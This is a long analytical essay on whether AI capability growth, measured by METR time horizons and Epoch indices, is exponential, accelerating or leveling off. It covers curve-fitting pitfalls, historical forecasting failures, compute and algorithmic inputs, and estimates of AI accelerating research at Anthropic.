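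Fast growth over one chosen period is weak evidence that the trend has changed, since random errors will make some periods look fast. A line with a bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, because it has more adjustable parameters. A better test is whether the bent line predicts new models' results more accurately.

In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the researchers ran this test on four measures:

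- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizons
- an index built from several maths benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which AIs write machine-learning code

They fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure, including a straight line, a line with one bend and several curves that steepen over time. They then checked how well each curve predicted the results of models released over the next six months, added one more data point and repeated the process. For METR's horizons, the first fits used only data up to January 2024.

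Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. Two separate lines predicted these measures best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher, and their line rose about two to three times as fast. Epoch AI notes that developers made several other changes in the same few months, so the split does not show which change caused the faster growth.

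The exception was WeirdML V2, for which a single straight line made the best predictions. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on work of that kind. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a break in this benchmark's trend.

The researchers checked whether their choice of models had produced the result. They repeated the analysis with record-setting models, with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and with two daily series of the best score so far. One series filled in the days between records with a gradual rise, to keep frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same every time. They also removed data points one at a time, or in short blocks for the daily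 series, to see whether a different curve would fit best.

I find this fairly convincing evidence of a break, with some reservations. The three measures that agree cover many of the same models and mostly test programming and maths, so they are not independent. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check automatically. The researchers also chose the split between reasoning and other models when they already knew that reasoning models had done well, though they didn't search the scores for the most favourable date, which makes the split less suspicious.

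The test is much less informative about the current pace. On each measure, several of the curves that steepen over time predicted about as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. These curves are close together over the period with data but separate quickly beyond it.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace since October 2025 points to a further speed-up, but the estimate is rough. Mowshowitz gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that the measure was an internal version of Epoch AI's index and that METR had to redact most of the evidence it found most informative. The two summaries also compare the past year with different earlier periods, March 2024 to October 2025 in Mowshowitz and the twelve months before October 2025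 in Cotra. If time horizons sped up by the same factor as the index, which nobody has shown, a doubling time of 3.6 months would shorten to 2.8 months at the low end of Mowshowitz's interval and 1.2 months at the high end.

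## Telling steady growth from growth that will change

No exponential trend can continue forever, so the rise in time horizons is almost certainly the first part of an S-shaped curve, as critics of AI forecasts often say. But this has little practical use unless someone can say when the curve will bend. Some forecasters have announced a levelling-off that did not come, and others have extended an accelerating curve well past the point where it broke down.

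### How an S-curve hides its ceiling

The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t0 is the inflection point, when the curve reaches half its ceiling and begins to flatten. An epidemic is the usual example. At first each infected person passes the disease on at a steady rate, but later more and more of the people they meet have already had it, so the spread slows.

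Long before the inflection point, the curve is almost the same as the exponential

E(t) = L · e^(k(t − t0))

Dividing one by the other gives

y/E = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t0))) = 1 − y/L

The logistic curve therefore falls below the matching exponential by a fraction y/L, the share of the ceiling already reached. The gap is 1% at 1% of the ceiling, 10% at 10%, and 50% at the inflection point.

A 10% gap between an exponential and a logistic curve is too small to see in most capability data. METR puts the historical error bars on its time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, as large as the gap at the inflection point. The growth rate is only a slightly better guide. On a logistic curve it equals k(1 − y/L), so at 10% of the ceiling a doubling time of 207 days has lengthened to 230, which is still inside METR's original 95% interval. The inflection point is then 3.2 of the original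 doubling times away. That is 22 months if horizons double every 7 months, and less than a year if they double every 3.6.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate k and very little about the ceiling L, and that the reverse is true of data from after the inflection point. They also describe a bias in S-curves fitted to something that is still growing, which tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, wherever the true ones are. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Analysts have kept predicting an imminent peak since then, and production has kept rising. In July 2020 a paper using a logistic model predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide.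 The count was already at least ten times higher when Sandberg and colleagues wrote.

Better data would solve the problem only if the true curve were logistic. In a logistic curve the percentage growth rate falls gradually from the start, so three perfect measurements are enough to calculate the ceiling. But Sandberg and colleagues give a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half the ceiling, and for these even infinitely many perfect measurements from below that point would not reveal the ceiling. *why sigmoids are so hard to predict* plots five curves that start out almost identically, though four end at ceilings between 0.5 and 2 and the fifth has no ceiling.

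Knowledge from outside the data can help a forecaster tell whether growth will slow. A disease cannot infect more people than there are, and a benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so a forecaster can reasonably fit a logistic curve to either. A time horizon has no such limit. METR does not fit a logistic curve to its time horizons, partly because it has seen no slowdown and small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

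### A fitted turning point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons. They used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art on its original 170 tasks, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Ten of the 15 came out in 2024 or 2025. METR's original paper had put the inflection point of such a curve far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated that it fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

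That date implies a low ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. A logistic curve with its midpoint between those two models levels off at a little over three hours.

The researchers also proposed a more detailed model, in which two kinds of ability multiply each other:

horizon = γ1 · base · (1 + γ2 · reasoning)

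Base ability comes from things like larger models and more data. Reasoning ability comes from the extra training that reasoning models get, and its term is zero for other models. The constants γ1 and γ2 set how much each contributes. In the main version, base and reasoning ability each follow their own logistic curve. The fitted inflection point for base ability was 21 November 2024, ten weeks after the release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model. For reasoning ability it was 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning occurs.

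Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible. A version for the 2026 ICML conference, *Position*, has the blunter subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially" but states the same aim.

Their paper compares five curves by mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and measured horizons:

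| Curve | Mean squared error | What the fitting procedure optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | Errors in the horizons themselves |
| Two-part logistic | 204 | Predictions of passes and failures on tasks |
| METR's exponential | 340 | Errors in the logarithms of the horizons |
| Two-part flexible curve | 512 | Predictions of passes and failures on tasks |
| Two-part exponential | 2,875 | Predictions of passes and failures on tasks |

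The single logistic curve looks far better than METR's exponential, but the logistic was fitted to raw times and the exponential to their logarithms. A fit to raw times is in effect a fit to the last few models, while a fit to logarithms must roughly match all seven years of data. Suppose a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 2 minutes instead of 2 seconds, and GPT-5 a horizon of 120 minutes instead of 137. In minutes, the squared error is about 4 for GPT-2 and 289 for GPT-5, so the small relative error on GPT-5 counts about 75 times as much. In doublings, the squared errors are about 35 and 0.04, so the error on GPT-2 counts about 950 times as much.

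The table scores every curve on raw horizons. The single logistic curve was fitted to raw horizons, but METR's line was not. In the last row, the two-part exponential has eight times the error of METR's exponential, even though it can reproduce that curve by setting the contribution of reasoning close to zero. The difference must therefore come from the fitting procedure rather than the shape of the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that their models have more adjustable parameters.

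Fitting raw times probably also explains much of why the inflection point comes early. On a linear scale, the models from late 2024 to late 2025 lie roughly on a straight line. A logistic curve is nearly straight around its middle, so the fitted midpoint falls somewhere among those models.

METR had already measured a model above the implied ceiling. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same original tasks. The lower end of the 95% interval was below two hours, so this result alone was weak evidence. Eleven days after the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with the lower end of its interval above five hours. That measurement used the enlarged task suite, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but dividing 12 hours by 1.55 still gives nearly 8 hours. By November 2026 Kinniment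 and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks.

The single curve therefore failed as a forecast almost immediately. The two-part model failed more slowly. It was supposed to follow METR's long-run line until July 2026, when that line reaches roughly four and a half hours, but Opus 4.6 was already well above that in February. The flattening it predicted after July has not appeared either. None of this refutes the claim that a good fit to 15 models proves little about the future, since the curve with the lowest error in the table was also the first to fail.

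### Early calls and the age of a trend

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the paper in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which compares it with two older series of forecasts. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that the decline in some countries' birth rates would slow, but the rates kept falling at the same pace. The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but solar power kept growing. Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens. He objects that forecasters keep placing the bend at the time they make the forecast, which is the same bias that Sandberg and colleagues found in fitted curves.

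These examples come from a list that Alexander calls a hall of fame of mistakes, so they cannot show how often early calls are wrong. Some trends do stop. Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record, which has stood since aircraft reached about 3,500 km/h.

According to Alexander, the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what produces it. For someone who knows nothing except how long the trend has lasted, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which says that it will probably last about as long again. The rule follows from one assumption, that the observer has come upon the trend at a random moment of its life. The fraction of that life already over is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the trend is T years old, it will end within another s years only if that fraction is at least T/(T + s). The probability is

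P = 1 − T/(T + s) = s/(T + s)

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it 7 years old. Under this rule, the chance that it ends within the next two years is 2/9, or 22%, and the chance that it ends within the next seven is one half. The mean remaining time is infinite because very long survival is too likely, so Alexander's statement that a trend lasts as long again "on average" is true only of the median.

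The answer depends heavily on the starting date chosen for the trend. Alexander says the relevant age is the time since the trend last changed. ryan_greenblatt and METR both found faster growth in later periods, and Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved faster than other models. If the trend is dated from o1-preview in September 2024, it was only about 20 months old in May 2026 and had about a 55% chance of ending within two years. A forecaster could defend either starting date.

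Another limit is that the rule estimates only when a trend will change, not whether growth will speed up or slow down. Someone who applied it in 2023 to the seven-month doubling time and expected a change within a few years was arguably right, but the change was that horizons started growing faster.

The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people begin to study a trend when it has become impressive, which may be at a typical stage of its life. Sandberg and colleagues discuss the 1993 version of this reasoning by the physicist J. Richard Gott. They think it can be applied cautiously to the date of an inflection point if the starting date is known, and they cite published criticisms of it. They reject it for the height of the curve, because a logistic curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, so an observer who arrives at a random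 moment is unlikely to find it halfway up.

Above all, the rule is for people who know nothing else about the trend. Forecasters know a lot about the money, chips and electricity that AI development uses, and any limits on these should change the estimate. Alexander acknowledges this, and offers the rule to people who distrust the detailed forecasts. The rule is a reasonable check on someone who is sure the trend will end next year, but the 22% figure should not be treated as a measurement.

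### One S-curve after another

A long exponential trend can consist of many short S-curves. Alexander describes the airspeed record this way. Propeller aircraft improved until they reached their limits, then jets replaced them and improved until they reached theirs. The record kept rising through three or four generations of aircraft, and it stopped rising when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

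A trend can stay exponential even though each technique behind it levels off, if each one multiplies the gains from earlier ones. Suppose every new technique eventually makes time horizons ten times longer, its effect follows an S-curve, and a new one arrives every two years. Horizons then grow tenfold every two years, which means they double every 7.2 months. On a logarithmic chart, the line has small waves that nobody would notice in noisy data.

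This only works if new techniques keep arriving. Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, keeps growing until the last one, and then levels off. Between those points, however, its growth rate falls each time a component flattens. With five components, the rate drops from five units to four, then three, and so on. On a logarithmic chart, the line gradually flattens. A fixed stock of techniques that all improve from the start therefore does not produce the straight line that METR found, but a steady supply of new ones can.

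Alexander disagrees with Ge and colleagues less about this mechanism than about what to assume when nobody can foresee the next technique. Ge and colleagues' curve flattens because it includes no further breakthroughs. Extending METR's line means assuming that breakthroughs will continue at about the same rate as since 2019. The record favours the second assumption for the next year or two, since anyone who assumed in early 2024 that nothing would follow the scaling of base models would have failed to predict reasoning models. The assumption is less convincing over longer periods, when the trend may need several more breakthroughs of the same size to continue.

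Forecasters can also argue for a slowdown from the details of one technique. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributed the difference to a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. That spending could grow very fast only while it was a small share of all computing costs, so the post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. This kind of argument is better than fitting an inflection point because it gives a cause that people can check. In November 2026 the measured doubling time was still 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year, so METR's figures did not yet show the predicted slowdown.

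### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and expect growth to keep accelerating. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in the journal Science. They collected 24 estimates covering the years from the time of Christ to 1958. As Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, explains, they fitted a model in which growth depends on a power of population:

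dN/dt = a · N^(1 + k)

N is the population and a is a constant. With k = 0 this is ordinary exponential growth. The best-fitting k was close to 1, which means that doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate as well. The idea behind it was that people who can communicate also cooperate, so a larger population is better at feeding itself and surviving. With k = 1 the solution is

N(t) = C / (t0 − t)

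where C is a constant and t0 is the date at which the formula gives an infinite population. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains. The fitted date was in late 2026, and the three researchers chose Friday 13 November. In 1960 that was 66 years away, so the next doubling was due in about 33 years, the one after it in about 17 and the one after that in about 8.

Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite number of people. But his curve matched two thousand years of population data with a typical error of about 7%, and it kept working for decades. Stuart Umpleby published an update in Science in 1987, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms notes that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway to 13 November 2026, when the curve reaches infinity. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, the population diverged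 from the curve around 2000. The formula gave about 27 billion people by 2020, but the actual population was below 8 billion, and it was a little over 8 billion on 13 November 2026.

The growth rate showed that the formula was failing long before the total did. In 1994 the formula required the population to be growing by 3% a year, but it was growing by about 1.5%, down from a peak of over 2% in the 1960s. The total still matched the formula only because the population had grown faster than the formula required in earlier decades. Someone who checks only whether the latest AI horizon is on a predicted curve, and not how fast recent horizons have risen, could miss a slowdown in the same way.

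The model's mechanism was plausible, since more people probably did produce more technology, which fed more people. But the formula didn't account for people choosing to have fewer children as they became richer and better educated. The data up to 1958 could not have shown how strong that effect would be.

### Horizons that grow faster than exponentially

One of the two main arguments that AI's doubling time should keep getting shorter comes from the definition of the horizon. An AI that could do everything people can do would succeed at more than half of tasks of any length, so its 50% horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR considers this a good argument. But a horizon can become infinite even if ability improves only steadily, as long as tasks stop getting harder beyond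 a certain length, for example because a one-year project needs few skills that a one-month project doesn't. The argument does not establish when the acceleration starts.

The other argument is that AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has about doubled and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. This feedback has the same form as the one in the population model, where growth depends on what has already grown. As with population, the feedback can be real and still be limited by something the equation leaves out.

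A small change in the rate of acceleration has a large effect on distant dates. Suppose each doubling takes a fixed fraction q of the time the previous one took. If the first takes D months, all the later doublings together take a finite time, and the horizon becomes infinite after D/(1 − q) months. With D = 3.6 and q = 0.9, that is three years. If q is exactly 1 it never happens. The following table starts from a 27-hour horizon and a first doubling of 3.6 months:

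| Each doubling takes | Time to one working month (167 hours) | Time to 125 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 8.7 months | 27 months |
| The same time | 9.5 months | 47 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 10.3 months | 90 months |

The date for month-long tasks hardly changes, because they are fewer than three doublings away, but the date for 125-year tasks moves by more than five years. METR makes the same point about the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group that Lifland and colleagues belong to. The model has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before, and there is little data to set it. According to METR, changing this parameter alone can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

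The project's own record shows how hard the rate is to guess. Its *AI 2027* scenario, from April 2025, included a faster-than-exponential curve for the 80% horizon. A commenter on tdo's page noted that the curve reached 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's horizon that August was 25 minutes, and considered this strong evidence against the curve. The best 80% horizons at the end of the year were around an hour or less. In November 2026, however, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. In even the most aggressive version of their updated model, the chance of a speed-up that large by then had been less than 4%.

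Their new forecast depends only partly on further acceleration. They expect that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will arrive in 2027. Several of the simple methods they tried leave out further speed-up from automation but still gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. As with the month-long tasks in the table, the predicted event is close enough that the shape of the curve matters less than the current pace and the choice of target.

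### What METR's results can separate

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, tested directly whether the data favour one shape over another. It used a statistical model from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each AI and the difficulty of each task at the same time, much as an exam board might do for students and questions. The author let ability follow four different paths over time: a straight line, which means exponential growth in horizons, a quadratic curve that accelerates, a power law that can bend either way, and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but three of them gave these dates, with 95% intervals in brackets:

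| Path of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The choice between a straight line and a quadratic moves the one-month date by ten months and the 125-year date by two and a half years. The fourth path, which levels off, almost never reached either horizon, so assuming a ceiling can remove both dates. The true uncertainty is wider than the intervals, because the calculation treats the human times as exact.

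The fitted power law showed accelerating growth, so within that family of curves the data gave no support for a slowdown. But the levelling-off curve fitted just as well, so this is weak evidence against a ceiling. Another curve tested, like the population formula, becomes infinite at a particular date. The estimated date hardly moved from the one assumed at the start, so the data contained almost no information about it.

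A METR researcher replied that the main analysis had left out the older models, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period since GPT-2. The author repeated the analysis with all the models and again found little difference between the four shapes. Adding the older models revealed a kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, which none of the smooth curves fit well. This agrees with the break Epoch AI found. Evidence that growth has already changed pace is therefore easier to find than evidence about how it will change next.

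Results from later in 2026 have not settled whether growth is steady. The straight-line version of the reanalysis had a doubling time of 4.3 months. At that pace, the roughly five hours of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 would grow to about 35 hours a year later. METR reported up to 27 hours on its harder tasks. This is evidence against a ceiling of a few hours, but because the tasks changed, the comparison is too rough to distinguish steady growth from a mild acceleration or slowdown.

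## The inputs that keep a trend going

Time horizons have risen year after year because AI companies have kept buying more chips, hiring more researchers and finding better ways to train models. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that these inputs will keep growing. That assumption is easier to check than an estimate of an S-curve's ceiling, because companies have budgets and chip factories have known plans.

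### Effective compute

Researchers measure computation, usually called compute, by counting arithmetic operations. Better algorithms let a company train an equally good model with fewer operations, so the count alone understates progress. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms. If a company uses four times as many operations as last year, and its new algorithms need a third as many for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

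Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat the time horizon as a power of effective compute:

h = c · (A · C)^γ

C is training compute, A is the gain from algorithms, c is a constant, and γ is how strongly horizons respond. Taking logarithms gives

growth rate of h = γ · (growth rate of A + growth rate of C)

where a growth rate is the yearly rise in the logarithm. If effective compute grows at half the rate, so does the horizon, and its doubling time becomes twice as long. With γ at one half, effective compute that doubles every 3.5 months produces horizons that double every 7 months. If effective compute slows to one doubling every 7 months, horizons double every 14.

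The data suggest that γ is close to one half. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, about 3.4-fold a year at METR's long-run pace. They estimate that algorithms add a gain of about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives twelvefold annual growth in effective compute, which puts γ just under 0.5. Doubling the horizon then takes about four times as much effective compute.

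The researchers tested the power law on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had used the same algorithms with very different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose roughly in a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened somewhat at the top, though less after they corrected for large models that had too little training data for their size. The results are modest support for the power law, since they cover only two families and the researchers inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks.

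### How fast the inputs are growing

Algorithmic gains are hard to measure because companies usually improve their algorithms and buy more chips at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. To estimate the effect of compute alone, they compared models within three Llama families and found that capability rose by an average of 0.168 units on their scale for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. They then subtracted this effect from the scores of the best models, and the remainder rose by 0.297 units a year. Gaining that much from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute. On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls about sixfold every year.

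The yearly gain from algorithms could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold, depending on the Llama family. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, and the central estimate attributes 0.30 of those units, a little over half, to algorithms. Training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to account for the remaining 0.25.

The same paper gives a formula for converting capability into time horizons. Combined with the 0.168, the formula implies a γ of about 0.6, so doubling the horizon takes three times as much effective compute instead of four.

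Other estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold progress a year for 2023 to 2025. It compares this with an older estimate of about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, which mainly covers the first stage of training. The higher figure tracks the model that reaches a given level of capability with the least compute, and matching a known result may be much easier than reaching it first.

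The money for compute has also grown quickly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates the combined revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini.

| Input | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research compute (Whitfill and colleagues) | 2018 to 2025 | about 3.4× |
| Algorithmic gain (Whitfill and colleagues) | up to 2025 | about 3.5× |
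| Algorithmic gain (Ho and colleagues) | up to 2025 | about 6×, range 1× to 50× |
| Revenue of leading companies (Todd) | 2024 | 3.2× |
| Revenue of leading companies (Todd) | 2025 | 4.7× |
| Revenue of leading companies (Todd) | 2026 to date, annualised | 8× |

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests an even larger role for algorithms. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders typically overestimated how many it used. If such overestimates grow from year to year, calculations like Ho and colleagues' count gains from algorithms as gains from compute.

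Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Progress in algorithms also depends on compute, because researchers need it to find out which new algorithms work.

### Rising effort behind a steady trend

Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is the best-documented case of a steady trend that needed more and more work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimated research effort by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The effort needed to sustain the doubling grew 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by about 7% a year, or by half every ten years.

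If the chip industry had employed only as many researchers in 2014 as it did in the early 1970s, chip density would have doubled about every 36 years. A chart of transistor counts doesn't show this, because the industry added researchers almost exactly as fast as the work got harder.

Whitfill and colleagues build the same idea into their model of AI:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) · X^λ

X is the compute that researchers spend on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, each percentage gain takes more experiments than the last. The growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of X, so algorithms improve at a steady pace only as long as compute for experiments keeps growing.

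A slowdown in compute growth matters more if it also slows algorithmic progress. Suppose time horizons double every seven months, with compute and algorithms contributing equally, and then the growth rate of compute halves. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, horizons would double every 9.3 months. If algorithmic progress also halved, they would double every 14 months.

The researchers applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They projected a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implied. At 80% success the delay was seven years, because more of the remaining growth fell in the slow period.

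The four-year delay for the 50% horizon now looks unlikely. Even at METR's original pace, horizons would grow from 27 hours in November 2026 to a month by May 2028, so most or all of that growth would come before OpenAI's compute growth was expected to slow. The argument still matters for year-long tasks and higher success rates.

### The share taken by reinforcement learning

A company can also speed up progress for a while by moving compute to where it has more effect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and heavier spending on reinforcement learning.

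This kind of growth has a limit. Suppose a company spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning. If the budget grows fourfold a year and spending on reinforcement learning grows 40-fold, the share reaches 10% after one year and 100% after two. From then on, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget. In practice, growth would slow earlier, because the company also needs compute for the first stage of training.

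The early-2026 prediction of a slowdown was based on this limit. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured a pace that had not yet slowed. But the forecast allowed until 2027 for a full return to seven-month doublings, and a doubling time fitted to models released over many months would be slow to reflect a recent change.

The reasoning may also have been right that reinforcement learning's contribution would start to shrink in 2026 but wrong about horizons, because something else could have made up for the loss. The most obvious candidate is AI's own contribution to research.

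### AI as an input to AI research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. The estimate does not measure how much faster the work goes.

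The estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

The public part of the case depends mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR says this gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's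 earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent unreleased Anthropic models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration applies only to the current pace, and other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, a point that *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also emphasises. This fits poorly with Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which progress speeds up only if compute growth does, but it does not refute the model, which also depends on compute for experiments. But Whitfill and colleagues had assumed that research labour, human or AI, was not holding progress back, and they warned that their forecast would fail if that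 changed.

Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR had little financial reason to please Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The public figures alone support some acceleration at Anthropic, but accepting the factor of two and AI's 80% share requires some trust in METR's judgment.

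If the factor of two is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Cotra explains why, and Ho and colleagues' figures can illustrate the steps. Before the acceleration, algorithms contributed 0.30 units a year and compute 0.25. If the total doubles to 1.10 and compute grows no faster, algorithms have to contribute 0.85, or 2.8 times as much as before. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, and only labour increases, research output grows with the square root of labour, so 2.8 times the output requires about eight times the labour.

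Cotra's own range for this step is four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten after several months of acceleration. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. The match is encouraging but is weak evidence, because people judge their own productivity poorly and weighting labour and experiments equally is a simplification.

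METR's report was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers to 2027. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's most bullish forecaster, had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

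One of their methods kept only the runs of their old model in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later, because most of the runs had been accelerating even more steeply than that. The result depends heavily on the 1.7. If METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers were the better guide, and AI still caused 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution would be about 1.3. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so 1.3 would not have been very surprising.

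### Feedback and its limits

AI's help with research shortens doubling times only if it grows faster than the research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research output as the last. If better AI also quadruples the available research labour, and compute for experiments stays the same, output doubles under Cotra's square-root rule, so the doubling time stays constant. If labour grows eightfold instead, output grows 2.8-fold and the next doubling takes about 30% less time. If labour only doubles, the next doubling takes about 40% longer.

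A one-off speed-up therefore does not last by itself. As new ideas became harder to find, companies used to compensate by hiring more people and buying more compute. Cotra points out that AI's contribution has to keep increasing if progress is to stay at twice the old pace without faster growth in compute.

The need to run experiments limits how much extra labour can speed up research. A researcher who thinks ten times faster still has to wait for a training run to finish, and a company with a fixed number of chips has to choose which ideas to test. AI could get more out of each unit of compute by choosing better experiments. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but the public cannot assess this finding because Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant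 contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

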